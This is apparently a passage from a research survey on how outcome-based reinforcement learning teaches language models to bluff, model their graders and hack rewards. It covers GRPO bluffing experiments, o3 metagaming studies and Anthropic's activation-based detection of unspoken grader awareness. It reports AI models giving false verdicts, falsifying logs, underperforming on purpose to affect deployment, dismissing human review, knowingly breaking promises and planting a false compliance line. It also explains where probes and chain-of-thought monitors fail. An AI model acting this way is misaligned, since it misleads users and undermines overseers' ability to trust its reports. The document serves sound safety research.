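| DERIVABLE | Valid proof | 1 |
| DERIVABLE | No valid proof | *b* |
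| UNDERIVABLE | Valid refutation | *r* |
| UNDERIVABLE | No valid refutation | 0 |

When the goal does not follow, no valid proof exists and the answer DERIVABLE is false, but the model still gets a reward of *b* every time it gives that answer. Bottman and Oblomkov call this answer a *bluff*. The model gets a reward of *r* for the honest verdict, but only if it also gets the refutation right.

A developer could avoid the problem here by setting *b* to zero. That is harder for claims such as "this program is correct", which are useful but hard to certify. The researchers therefore built a second version of the task from short Python programs, half of them with a single bug. The model gets a reward of 0.3 for answering CORRECT about any program, whether or not it has a bug. For answering BUGGY, it gets a reward of *r* if it supplies an input on which the program goes wrong, and nothing otherwise.

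### When bluffing pays

Let *p* be the model's success rate at producing valid refutations. Suppose it writes *n* answers to an underivable problem, of which *k* are bluffs and the rest are attempts at a refutation. A bluff earns *b* and an attempt earns *pr* on average, so the average reward in the group is [*kb* + (*n* − *k*)*pr*] / *n*. Subtracting this average from each reward gives the expected advantages:

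bluff: (*n* − *k*)/*n* · (*b* − *pr*)

attempt: *k*/*n* · (*pr* − *b*)

Whatever the mixture of answers, training favors bluffs if *b* is larger than *pr* and attempts if it is smaller. Honesty should therefore survive when

*pr*/*b* > 1

The researchers measured *p* = 0.77 for their main model before reinforcement learning. With that value and *r* = 1, the ratio is about 0.86 if *b* is 0.9. In a group of eight answers with three bluffs, each bluff has an expected advantage of about +0.08 and each attempt about −0.05, so the model should learn to bluff. If *b* is 0.5, the ratio is 1.54, and the expected advantage is about −0.17 for each bluff and +0.10 for each attempt, so the model should stay honest.

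This version of GRPO leaves out the usual division by the group's standard deviation. Bottman and Oblomkov calculate that with the division, their main model's threshold would fall to *r* = *b*, a ratio of 0.77. The example with *b* = 0.9 would then favor honesty. They did not train any models with the division.

The seven conditions used to test the threshold covered logic problems of two difficulties, two code models and a set of grade-school math problems. No run with a ratio above 1 had collapsed into bluffing by the end, while most runs with a ratio well below 1 collapsed completely. The main model, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 fine-tuned on examples of the task, started out about 99 percent honest on underivable problems. At a ratio of 0.8 or less, that rate fell to zero within 100 steps.

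### A race near the threshold

Some runs slightly below the threshold moved toward bluffing and then recovered. Below the threshold, training makes attempts at refutation rarer, but it also makes the remaining attempts better because the checker rewards only valid refutations. If the success rate passes *b*/*r* while attempts are still common, the honest verdict earns more reward than bluffing and the model returns to it. If the attempts die out first, training can no longer improve them.

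At a ratio of 0.95, the success rate had to rise from 0.77 to about 0.81. It reached 0.86 or 0.87, and all four runs recovered, including one in which honesty had fallen to 6 percent.

The researchers tested this explanation with a lottery. On underivable problems, it paid *r* for the honest verdict with a probability of 0.77, whether or not the refutation was valid. The average pay matched the checker's at the start of training, but the lottery gave the model no reason to write better refutations. The table shows the main model's share of honest verdicts on underivable problems at the end of training:

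| *pr*/*b* | With the checker | With the lottery |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0% in three runs | 0% |
| 0.93 | 76% and 35% | 0% |
| 0.95 | 68–85% in four runs | 0–1% in four runs |
| 1.07 | 94% and 96% | 87% |
| 3.00 | 100% | 100% |

Late in training at a ratio of 0.95, the share of the model's attempts that the checker accepted was 12 percentage points higher than before training. About 11 of those points came from doing better on the same problems, so little of the increase came from the model giving up on hard problems.

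Near the threshold, whether a run recovers depends on luck. The two checked runs at 0.93 were similar for 30 steps, and the one that later recovered was the first to fall further. Bottman and Oblomkov built a simulation of the race and fitted it to runs at other ratios. In the simulation, the chance of recovery was zero at a ratio of 0.80, between 15 and 59 percent at 0.93, and 100 percent at 0.95, which is consistent with the results. They also tested a harder set of problems at a ratio of 0.92. Before those runs had finished, they recorded a prediction that each of three checked runs had a 4 to 13 percent chance of recovering within 160 steps. None did, though all three ended well above the lottery runs.

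The effect of a reward also depends on what the model can already do. In one run, the researchers trained the main model for 100 steps at a generous ratio of 3 and then cut the ratio to 0.95. It stayed at least 89 percent honest, whereas models that started at 0.95 fell to between 6 and 48 percent before they recovered. By the time of the cut, the main model's success rate had risen enough that honesty earned more reward than bluffing.

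### The pull from the other problems

The simple threshold ignores the problems whose goal does follow. On those, UNDERIVABLE is wrong and pays nothing, so training pushes the model away from it. Both kinds of problem use the same two verdicts, so some of that push carries over to the underivable problems and makes bluffing more likely there. With this effect included, a training step makes the model more honest, to a first approximation, exactly when

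*p̃r*/*b* > 1 + *κ*, where *κ* = *s* · *Vc* / (*Wb*)

The correction *κ* depends on how unsettled the model's verdicts are. *W* measures this for the underivable problems and *V* for the derivable ones. A problem that gets each verdict half the time adds ¼ to the total, and a problem that always gets the same verdict adds nothing. The success rate *p̃* is an average that gives more weight to unsettled problems. The model loses *c* when it answers UNDERIVABLE but the goal follows. *s* measures how far an update on one kind of problem moves the verdicts on the other. It is 0 if the two move independently and 1 if the model shifts all its verdicts together.

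The researchers measured *s* from the models' gradients. It was close to 1 in every model, and 0.89 in the Qwen code model. In that model's task, *c* equals *b*, and *V* and *W* were nearly equal, so *κ* was about 0.9. Expressed in terms of the ordinary success rate, the ratio would have to exceed about 2.1 for honesty to rise from the first step.

The correction shrinks during training, because the model soon settles on DERIVABLE for the problems where it is right. A run with a ratio between 1 and 1 + *κ* should therefore dip toward bluffing and then climb back. The dip was small on the logic problems, where the main model fell from 99 percent honest to between 84 and 94 percent at ratios of 1.07 and 1.25, then returned to at least 94 percent. The dip was much larger on code. At a ratio of 1.25, the share of buggy programs that the Qwen model called buggy fell from 66 percent to zero and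 had recovered to only 39 percent by step 100.

### Paying the honest verdict too much

Raising *r* to prevent bluffing has a limit, because the spillover also works in the other direction. A very high reward for answering BUGGY on buggy programs also pushes the model toward that verdict on correct ones. Above a certain ratio, this push outweighs the reward for calling them correct. Bottman and Oblomkov use the measured gradients to estimate this limit at about 2.2 for both code models, barely above the ratio at which honesty rises from the start.

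At a ratio of 2, both models called about 78 percent of correct programs correct at the end of training, close to where they had started. At a ratio of 3, that share fell within 40 steps to 13 percent for the Qwen model and 30 percent for Phi-3.5-mini. By step 100 it had recovered only to 45 and 52 percent. At that point the models found around nine in ten of the buggy programs, but they also called about half of the correct ones buggy. Each result comes from a single run.

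A simple calculation also puts the turning point near 2. Half of the training programs are correct, so a model that couldn't tell correct programs from buggy ones would get an average reward of *pr*/2 by always answering BUGGY and *b* by always answering CORRECT. Always answering BUGGY gives a higher reward once *pr*/*b* exceeds 2.

When the researchers trained the Qwen model only on buggy programs, at a ratio of 1.25, the early dip disappeared, but after 30 steps the model called every correct program buggy. In *PreciseCoder*, Zhan, Chai and colleagues (2026) found a milder drift of this kind in ordinary training on unit tests. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to repair buggy programs and rewarded it only for passing the tests. When asked to fix programs that were already correct, the model left 31 percent unchanged before training and 19 percent after.

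None of this requires a model to represent its grader. Training on one set of problems shifts the model's verdict on others, and the shift can reduce its reward. The math problems show this most clearly. The safe answer there was "I don't know", and a wrong answer carried a penalty. When the penalty was four times its threshold value, a 1.5-billion-parameter model learned to abstain on at least 99 percent of problems, including every problem it had solved in all eight attempts before training. Answering those problems would have earned more reward, so a model that predicted its reward for each problem should have kept answering them. A general drift toward abstaining is therefore the better explanation.

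### What the frozen probe found

The collapsed logic models answered DERIVABLE to almost every problem. Either they no longer distinguished the two kinds of problem, or they still distinguished them but gave the same answer.

To find out which, Bottman and Oblomkov trained a linear probe to separate derivable from underivable problems, using the main model's activations before reinforcement learning. They took the activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the model begins its answer, and chose the layer where the probe worked best. At that layer, it classified 99 percent of held-out problems correctly. They then froze the probe and applied it to the models after reinforcement learning.

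A frozen probe is a harder test than one refitted after training, because a refitted probe could succeed by finding the distinction in a new place. GRPO can move such a distinction a long way. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) found that the direction separating reasoning from memorization after training had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.45 with the original, where 1 would mean no change.

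The researchers measured the frozen probe's success by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The AUROC is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen derivable problem higher than a randomly chosen underivable one. A value of 1 means that the probe ranks every such pair correctly, and 0.5 means that it does no better than random guessing. The measure depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't require a threshold between the two classes.

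The frozen probe's AUROC was between 0.92 and 0.99 across the ten collapsed models trained from the main model, four with the checker and six with the lottery. Even in the worst case, a model that called every underivable problem derivable, the probe ranked about 92 percent of pairs correctly.

But the probe's scores had shifted upward in the collapsed models. Before training, a score above zero meant "derivable" and a score below zero meant "underivable". Underivable problems still averaged between −9 and −18 in the models that ended honest, but they averaged between +2 and +13 in the collapsed models, where derivable problems averaged between +22 and +27. With its original cutoff at zero, the probe therefore labeled 55 to 98 percent of the collapsed models' underivable problems as derivable, in line with the models' false answers.

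### What the shifted scores mean

After reinforcement learning, the probe could still distinguish the problems along nearly the same direction, although the underivable ones had shifted toward the rewarded answer. The probe should have lost the ability to rank the problems if training had replaced the model's representation of what follows from the rules with a tendency to give the rewarded answer. The result is therefore good evidence that, in these models, training added the bluff to that representation without replacing it. The models resemble the predictor in the diamond thought experiment, which represents the tampering but omits it from its answer.

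There is much less evidence about whether the models learned to model the grader. Nobody looked for a feature that represents "this answer will be rewarded", and a uniform preference for one verdict would explain the collapsed models' answers without such a feature.

The probe may also be detecting the model's upcoming answer rather than the truth. The two almost always agreed when the researchers fitted the probe, and *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows that a probe fitted this way can't distinguish them. A direction that mixes the two would fit the results well, since the surviving order follows the truth and the shift follows the answer. The researchers did not steer the models along this direction, so it isn't known whether the collapsed models used the distinction it encodes.

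The reward may have helped preserve the distinction. A collapsed model still earned 1 for a valid proof and only 0.6 for an unsupported DERIVABLE, so training kept rewarding it for working out what could be derived. A verifier that accepts a lone colon as an answer doesn't reward that work, and the same probe might be less accurate on a model trained with one.

The models were small, with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, and trained for at most 200 steps. The probe result comes from one synthetic task and a linear probe at one token position. It held on the harder logic problems, where the probe's AUROC in six collapsed models was between 0.90 and 0.95, although the probe had been only 90 percent accurate there to begin with. Bottman and Oblomkov report no probe results for the code models, so it isn't known whether a model that calls every program correct still represents which ones have bugs.

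A developer who fitted this probe before training and used it with its original cutoff as a lie detector afterwards would have accepted most of the bluffs, even though the activations still held the truth. Moving the cutoff to a point between the two groups of scores would fix much of this, but the developer would need some problems with known answers to find that point.

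## OpenAI's o3: reasoning about graders and acting on beliefs about them

Bottman and Oblomkov's experiment left open whether their small models represented the grader. Larger reasoning models write out chains of thought, and some of these discuss graders. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, studied such reasoning in OpenAI's o3. They used checkpoints from a part of its reinforcement learning that targeted only capabilities, before any safety training. Four months later, Højmark and colleagues tested whether checkpoints from the same run act on their beliefs about the grader.

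### Reasoning about unseen graders

Schoen and Nitishinskaya use *metagaming* to mean a model's reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the scenario in its prompt. They borrow the word from tabletop games, where it means choosing a move using knowledge from outside the game. A model is metagaming if it speculates about tests nobody has mentioned, but not if it discusses the tests in its instructions.

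One scenario gave the late checkpoint an impossible software task, to see whether it would falsely claim to have finished. The model considered whether "there could be hidden tests not visible" to it, and whether they would catch its workaround for a requirement. In a scenario that tempted it to falsify a log, it guessed that scoring might depend on "certain keywords" in its response. When it had to give a safety board a copy of survey answers it had submitted privately, it considered changing the answers in the copy, then worried that a "hidden evaluation" might compare the two versions.

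Most of the coding models that special-cased their tests could read them. Here the model was predicting what an unseen grader would check, which requires some model of the grader, though not an accurate one. A model that correctly recognized a safety test but wrongly concluded that the test rewards obeying dangerous instructions would still be metagaming. The model also doesn't need a settled view of its situation; in the log scenario, it referred to both "the evaluation" and "the training environment".

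### Growth during capabilities training

Schoen and Nitishinskaya first measured how often the model wrote that it was in an alignment test (a test of whether it would deceive people or otherwise act against their wishes). On these tests, the share of samples containing such a remark rose from 2 to 20.6 percent over the training run, although the training included no alignment tests. On capability tests, which consisted of hard engineering tasks, the share stayed at zero. Metagaming in general, as measured by a monitor that read the chains of thought, rose on both kinds of test.

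Longer reasoning, which gives a model more chances to mention a grader, doesn't explain the increase. In the log scenario, the share of samples with metagaming rose steadily while the amount of reasoning stayed about the same. A footnote in the OpenAI blog version of the post also reports no significant improvement in the model's ability to tell test transcripts from real ones when researchers asked it afterwards. Training seems to have increased the model's inclination to think about graders and tests more than its ability to recognize them.

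The reasoning also depended on the incentives in the scenario. In one quiz, the researchers told the model that it was being evaluated and that scoring above a certain threshold would block its deployment. The model reasoned more and more about being evaluated as training went on. This reasoning did not increase when the researchers instead said that a score below the threshold would block deployment. A fixed habit of mentioning evaluations should have shown up in both versions.

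These passages are hard to count because a search for the word "grader" would miss many of them. During training, the model increasingly used words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" for oversight outside the scenario, which the researchers noticed only after a lot of manual reading. It also used "Redwood", apparently after the safety organization Redwood Research, for almost anything to do with deception or evaluation.

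The model came to think more about its graders, but the rate of successful reward hacking that the researchers observed across the training environments remained very low. Most of the reward must therefore have come from doing the tasks, unless the model was hacking in ways that nobody noticed. Thinking about a grader can even help with doing a task. For example, a programmer who wonders what the hidden tests will check may write code that handles more inputs. In this run, reasoning about the grader probably developed alongside the model's ability to solve problems rather than replacing it.

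The reasoning still isn't harmless, since the model also searched its environment more often for the grader it assumed was there. In several alignment tests, it acted badly about as often at the end of training as at the start, or more often, even though it recognized more of them as tests. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not tell from its chains of thought why it acted badly.

### From late training to the released model

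OpenAI gave o3 safety training before releasing it. Schoen and Nitishinskaya compared the released model with the late checkpoint:

| Scenario | Samples with metagaming | Samples with misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| Quiz where a high score blocks deployment | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |
| Impossible software task | 62.1% → 58.3% | Not given |
| Log that the model could falsify | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |

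The released model deliberately did badly on the quiz more often, apparently in part because of how a high score would affect its deployment.

Both the metagaming and the falsification nearly disappeared in the log scenario, but this could have happened in two ways. The model may have learned to value honesty for its own sake when reporting readings, and so no longer needed to think about the grader. Or it may still have worked out that the grader now wanted honesty, and stopped writing this down. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say they can't yet tell which happened. Baker and colleagues had seen suspicious reasoning vanish while cheating continued, and Anthropic has found signs in newer models' activations that the models are aware of a grader they never mention.

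OpenAI's version of the post describes an attempt to steer both the late checkpoint and the released o3 along a direction for "evaluation" as opposed to "deployment", with mixed results. On some tests, adding the direction and subtracting it each removed the misaligned actions, which is inconsistent with the model choosing its behavior based on whether it thinks it is being tested. The researchers took this as support for their view that "evaluation or deployment" is the wrong concept for this model. They do not report trying to steer along a direction for the grader itself.

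Metagaming seems to be rare in ordinary use. The researchers confirmed it in about 0.01 percent of a sample of OpenAI's internal coding conversations and about 0.03 percent of a sample of ChatGPT's replies, although these samples came from different models. They also report that metagaming grew during more recent training runs, as it did during o3's.

### A number and a hint about reward

In the alignment tests, the model had so much to reason about that it was hard to tell what decided its answer. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a much simpler setup. For example, the prompt asks for an even number but also contains what looks like stray metadata indicating that an odd number earns reward. The *gaming rate* is how often the model follows this hint instead of the instruction.

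The late checkpoint had a consistently higher gaming rate than the early checkpoint or the released o3. It ignored the hint when the field had a name such as "cost" or "loss", so it was not just following any odd remark in the prompt. The model became more likely to follow hints labeled "score" or "grade" as training progressed. It even followed a hint written in a programming language designed to be almost unreadable, decoding it step by step in its chain of thought.

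To check whether the conflicting requests in the prompt had simply confused the model, the researchers added statements that following the hint would be misaligned and unwanted. The late checkpoint still sometimes followed it. It also did so when the prompt warned that almost every response would be checked for compliance. When another version warned that a human would review the reasoning behind any violation, the model sometimes persuaded itself that this was a bluff, writing that "there is no actual human review".

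These results are hard to explain unless the model has some representation of reward that affects its answer. But the prompt told the model about the reward, and the task was artificial, with little at stake. According to the post, the model also considered nearly every possible interpretation of the prompt, often repeatedly. Its behavior may depend on which interpretation it happened to settle on.

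### Two copies with opposite beliefs

Højmark and colleagues wanted to change a model's beliefs about its grader without mentioning the grader in the prompt. A capable model may disbelieve a strange claim in its prompt, or take the claim as a sign that it is being tested and do whatever it thinks the tester wants. So they trained the model on synthetic documents written as if the claim were true, a technique Anthropic had used to build its model with a hidden objective.

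Their claims were about matters of taste in Python, such as whether to build a list with a loop that adds one item at a time or with a *list comprehension*, which does the same in a single line. One document was the script of an imaginary video in which an engineer says that OpenAI's graders reward comprehensions. The documents described what the grader rewards but not how models behave, because a model might imitate the behavior it read about regardless of the reward.

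Their first attempts failed. If the documents state that the grader likes comprehensions and the model starts using them, it may be trying to please the grader, but it may also have inferred that users like comprehensions too. Højmark and colleagues call this kind of inference *belief transfer*, and they observed it in a model they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership. After reading documents about a fictional European law requiring comprehensions, the model concluded that the leadership must support the law and began using comprehensions.

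They solved this by making the grader's preferences conflict with someone else's. They trained one copy of the model on documents in which the grader favors comprehensions and users prefer loops, and another copy on documents that say the reverse. Each side had about 4,600 documents, and the total length was the same for both. For other pairs of copies, they replaced the users with OpenAI's leadership or the fictional European law. The law served as a control because a model has little reason to follow it.

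Both copies then wrote code for the same tasks, with nothing in the prompt about anyone's taste. The *grader gap* is the difference in how often they used the feature:

gap = *R*(grader wants *f*, rival wants not-*f*) − *R*(grader wants not-*f*, rival wants *f*)

*f* is the feature, such as list comprehensions, and *R* is the share of programs that contain it. If the copy whose grader favors comprehensions uses them in 70 percent of its programs, and the copy whose grader favors loops uses them in 30 percent, the gap is 40 points. A model that uses comprehensions 70 percent of the time out of habit does so in both copies, so its gap is zero. A negative gap means the model follows the rival rather than the grader.

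Percentage points can understate a change when a feature is already very common or very rare, so the researchers also measured the gap in log-odds, replacing each rate *R* with ln(*R* / (1 − *R*)). On this scale, the 40-point gap between 70 and 30 percent is about 1.7, while the 9-point gap between 99 and 90 percent is about 2.4.

### The gap over o3's training

The researchers applied this method to four checkpoints of o3, from early to late in its capabilities training. Besides comprehensions, they tested the choice between single and double quotation marks, and between code that handles errors and code that stops when something goes wrong. Testing these choices with every pairing of authorities, in both directions, required 36 trained copies of each checkpoint. They averaged the results over 14 coding tests, counting only the style of the code toward the gap. Ten of the tests placed the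 coding task inside a moral conflict, such as whether to disable an oversight system.

The gap in the grader's favor grew from the early to the late checkpoint against all three rivals. The researchers estimated the probability that each increase was real at 100 percent, after rounding. Gaps between pairs of other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed much less. If training had only made the model more obedient to whatever authority it had read about, those gaps should have grown too.

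The results behind this average varied by task. The increase was clear on short Python tasks and on a task that involved breaking a promise. On programming exercises that the model solved as an agent, the probability of an increase was only 60 to 81 percent, depending on the rival. On coding tasks with an ethical dilemma, the gap between the grader and users more likely shrank than grew.

One possible explanation is that the late checkpoint was more likely to remember the documents while it worked. It mentioned their contents more often in its chains of thought, even when its reasoning was the same length. To allow for this, the researchers kept only samples in which the model correctly recalled an authority's taste, and the average gap still grew. But this check relied on very few samples, since at most 1.1 percent of the early checkpoint's samples qualified on each of the ten tasks with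 a moral conflict.

The model's chains of thought also mentioned the grader's preferences far more than anyone else's, and almost never mentioned what users or the leadership wanted. When the researchers questioned it directly, it could usually recall both. So in many of these programs the model probably thought only of the grader's preferences, rather than weighing them against its developers' preferences and siding with the grader.

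This may itself be a sign of what a model is trying to do. The researchers had trained one open model to please OpenAI's leadership. After it read documents in which the leadership disagreed with the European law, it correctly stated what the law favored only 27 percent of the time, compared with every time when it read only the documents about the law. It could learn the fact, but it tended to lose track of it when the leadership wanted something else.

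They also considered whether later checkpoints might find documents about graders more believable than those about the other authorities. When asked to rate how realistic the documents were, the late checkpoint gave slightly lower scores than the early one for all four authorities, which is weak evidence against this. Another possibility is that a better programmer associates code style more closely with graders than with company leaders. A fair test would set the grader against Python's official style guide, but the researchers have not yet run one.

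### When honesty depends on the grader

Quotation marks don't matter much, so Højmark and colleagues repeated the experiment, this time testing honesty. In one set of documents, the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. In the other, the grader rewards honesty, and the leadership wants the task finished.

The model then received a programming task that it could complete only with a restricted tool. To get the access it needed, it had to promise a supervisor never to use that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

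| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint's honesty depended heavily on what the model believed the grader rewarded. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, gave a similar result.

The 87 percent is close to the rate at which the late checkpoint broke its promise before reading any documents. Learning that the grader rewards finishing the task therefore did not make the model more dishonest, and nearly all the difference came from learning that the grader rewards honesty. Perhaps the model already assumed that its graders rewarded only finished tasks, which would be a reasonable conclusion from its training. But the documents also discussed honesty and promises at length, which may have made both copies more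 honest than they would otherwise have been.

In one sample, which the researchers selected as an illustration, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership regards any broken commitment as a failure, and worked out that its tests would fail if it kept its word. It decided to make the promise and break it, noting, "This is explicit deception: a broken promise with the supervisor." At least in this sample, the model understood what it was doing and what its developers wanted, but based its answer on what it expected the grader to accept.

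### Testing the measure on other models

Nobody knows independently whom o3 is trying to please, so Højmark and colleagues tried their method on models where they had a good idea of the answer. They trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to please users, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, every gap favored the authority the copy was trained to please. For example, the copy trained to please the grader favored it over users by 81 points when the feature was comprehensions.

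The method did less well on the copy trained to please users. On three of the four tests, that copy's average gap slightly favored the grader over users. The researchers point out that gpt-oss-120b favored the grader before this training and that this copy learned its role least well. Training still moved its gaps toward users, so the measure detected the direction of the change but not the copy's final allegiance.

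A more independent test used two models from Redwood Research, which had trained them with RLVR on programming problems until they learned to edit the tests. Højmark's team had no part in that training. The figures below are for comprehensions on short Python tasks, averaged over the three rivals:

| Model | Grader gap without hacking training | Grader gap after hacking training |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
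| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

Redwood had already noticed that gpt-oss-120b learned to reward hack faster and reasoned about reward more explicitly, which is consistent with its larger gap. The documents were also all about OpenAI's graders and leadership, which were less relevant to Kimi K2.5 because it is not an OpenAI model.

The increase in gpt-oss-120b's gap is better evidence of grader-modeling than the test hacking itself, which a narrow habit could explain. The documents never mentioned editing tests. If the model had learned only to edit tests, a document about the grader's preferences for loops should not have affected its code much. The model apparently learned something more general about satisfying graders from hacking its tests.

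But the two hacking models don't provide a known answer as the purpose-built ones do, because Redwood knew that they hacked, but not whether they represented their grader and tried to satisfy it. Højmark and colleagues expected a larger gap from such models, so finding one supports the measure only if that expectation was right. The purpose-built models have a different weakness, because they learned their roles by imitating a fairly small number of examples, and the researchers suspect that this teaches surface patterns more than deep preferences.

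### What happened when the prompt stated the conflict

The researchers tried a much cheaper version of the experiment, where the prompt stated the preferences of the grader and the rival. Both o3 checkpoints favored the grader under every condition. But the grader's lead over the rival did not grow consistently over training, and in many comparisons it was larger at the early checkpoint. When the conflict appeared in the user's message, the lead over users rose from 56 to 69 points between the early and late checkpoints, while the lead over OpenAI's leadership fell from 50 to 48.

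Højmark and colleagues think that metagaming spoiled this version. They found examples of models treating the stated conflict as a test and deliberately choosing against the grader. The reasoning of GPT-5.5, a later safety-trained model, described the prompt as a possible "trap to see if model chooses grading over OpenAI". Adding a short tag that hinted at a hidden purpose changed GPT-5.5's gaps from 19 and 40 points in the grader's favor to 9 and 5 points against it. However, such clear cases were rare in the o3 checkpoints. The late checkpoint was also worse at following instructions on an unrelated benchmark, which would shrink its gaps regardless of its beliefs about graders.

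This reasoning risks being circular, because one of the researchers' reasons for trusting the documents over the prompts is that the documents showed the increase the researchers expected. The prompt version had passed its own validation, correctly identifying which authority the researchers had told the o3 checkpoints to please. So a method can recover a preference that researchers have planted and still fail to rank real checkpoints correctly.

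There are better reasons to prefer the documents. A model has less to be suspicious of when the conflict isn't in the prompt. The researchers searched about 21,000 of the o3 checkpoints' samples for signs that the model doubted what it had read and found none, though it may have had doubts it didn't write down. Schoen and Nitishinskaya also found that metagaming grew, which is consistent with the growth in the gap, although both results come from the same training run and several people worked on both studies.

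### What the contrast rules out and leaves open

The contrast rules out several innocent explanations for a positive gap. A habit would affect both copies equally, so it can't explain the gap. The model can't be using comprehensions to serve users if it has learned that users want loops. General deference to authority can't explain why the gaps grew mainly when the grader was involved. The remaining explanation is that the model's beliefs about its grader affected its answers, and that this effect grew over o3's training. Few of the other cases offer such direct evidence.

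However, the gap measures the grader's influence only relative to a rival's. A gap of 40 points over OpenAI's leadership could mean that the grader has a strong influence on the model or that the leadership's views on loops have very little. The gap would be zero whether the model ignored both or gave them equal weight. The researchers also did not test every authority a model might follow. OpenAI's Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, might have outweighed the grader.

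The gap also doesn't show whether the model values the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes related motives, such as wanting each action to be reinforced or wanting to be deployed regardless of reward. A model with any of these motives could have a reason to write loops once it learned that the grader rewards them.

These motives are hard to separate, as the discussion under the post on the toy environment shows. One reader argued that the late checkpoint was probably just pursuing the immediate reward, since a model with long-term plans would not reveal that something was wrong with it by following such an obvious hint. Someone replied that the model had not yet been through any training that penalized looking misaligned, so it had little reason to hide. The same person concluded that "we can't tell what it is",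 because nearly any question about reward led the model into layers of speculation about what the questioner wanted it to think.

The practical difference could be large. A model that values approval for its own sake should behave well as long as it believes a good grader is watching, but one that uses approval to gain something else has no reason to keep behaving well once the grader can no longer affect what it wants. Both would have the same grader gap in a test with the grader present.

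The experiment's most important limit for understanding what outcome rewards teach is that the researchers supplied the beliefs. The late checkpoint used what it had read about its grader, but the experiment did not test what it had learned about its real graders during training. A model could have a large gap without knowing which errors its verifier accepts, or a small gap despite knowing them in detail, if it used that knowledge only in tasks resembling its training. The gap measures how readily a model acts on a belief about its grader, and o3's training seems to have increased that readiness while its successful reward hacking stayed rare.

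## Claude Mythos 5: unspoken awareness of being graded

Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not tell whether o3, after its safety training, had stopped thinking about its grader or only stopped mentioning it. Finding out requires looking at a model's activations. Anthropic did this for the June 2026 system card of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which have the same weights but different safeguards. During training, the model had sometimes seemed aware of how it would be graded. Anthropic found that in some coding environments the model often represented a grader that it never mentioned. Suppressing this representation changed how the model presented its work much more than it changed the work itself.

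The measurements come from another version of the model, and Anthropic warns that its important differences from the released Mythos 5 could lead to significantly different results.

### Turning activations into text

Anthropic's main tool is the *natural language autoencoder* (NLA), which describes the activation at a single token in a few short passages of text. Unlike a probe, which can find only the property researchers train it to find, an NLA doesn't require them to choose a property in advance. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced the method a month before the system card appeared.

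An NLA consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The *verbalizer* receives an activation *h* and writes a description of it. The *reconstructor* sees only the description and produces an estimate *ĥ* of the original activation. The researchers train both to make the estimate as close as possible, and measure success by the share of variance explained:

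share explained = 1 − (average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²) / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²)

Here *h̄* is the average activation. A reconstructor that always returned the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The NLAs for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

The verbalizer is itself trained on an outcome reward. The reward depends on how well the reconstructor, which serves as the grader, can rebuild the activation from the verbalizer's description, whether or not that description is true or even readable. To keep the descriptions readable, the researchers first trained the verbalizer on summaries in which Claude Opus 4.5 guessed what a language model would be thinking about at the end of a passage. They acknowledge that these guesses introduce unknown biases.

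The resulting descriptions contain many false details. For example, one description of a text about Korean historical records named a source that the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme are more reliable than claims about details, and that claims repeated at several tokens are more reliable than isolated ones. They could check claims about the text but not claims about what the model was thinking. The verbalizer might also add its own inferences. If an activation looks typical of a coding exercise, the verbalizer could infer a grader that the model under study had not considered.

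An experiment on Claude Opus 4.6 gives some reason to trust NLA descriptions that mention reward. The prompt, adapted from the toy environment in the o3 study, asked for an odd number but hinted that even numbers earn reward. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward, while the NLA's descriptions did mention it. The researchers replaced "reward" with "penalty" in those descriptions, used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations at one token of the prompt. This made the model much more likely to give an odd number. Adding a random vector had a smaller effect.

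The edit changed only what the description said about reward, so it probably worked by changing the model's belief about reward, not just by making certain words more likely. However, small changes to the prompt altered the model's behavior in this environment, and the behavior did not seem to recur with the public version of the model.

An NLA can also suggest whom a misleading remark is meant for. In one training episode, Claude Mythos Preview had to complete a task without using macros, a kind of programming shortcut. It used one anyway and put the false line "No_macro_used=True" at the top of its program. The line could have been meant for a user, a grader or nobody in particular. The NLA's descriptions presented it as a way to mislead a grader.

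NLAs can also miss things. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied them to a version of the model that Anthropic had built to please reward models. The descriptions mentioned that motive only when the NLA was for a layer just before the middle of the network. Descriptions from an NLA for a later layer mentioned some of the individual biases but never the reward models.

### How often the model represented a grader

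Anthropic divided its coding environments by their risk of *grader hacking*, which it defines as exploiting a model-based grader. In the high-risk environments, model-based graders scored aspects of the model's behavior.

The researchers picked 50 random tokens from the model's own text in each episode, ran the NLA on their activations, and used a classifier to mark the descriptions that showed awareness of a grader. A Claude model then reviewed each episode using a summary of the environment and the transcript, the marked descriptions, and the text around the corresponding tokens. It judged whether the episode really showed awareness that the model had not put into words, and whether that awareness was *nominal* or *exploitative*. Nominal awareness means only that the model represents that a grader exists. Exploitative awareness means that it considers how the grader will interpret its actions.

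The second review matters because the classifier could err on any of the 50 tokens. If it wrongly marked one description in a thousand, about 5 percent of episodes would contain at least one false mark.

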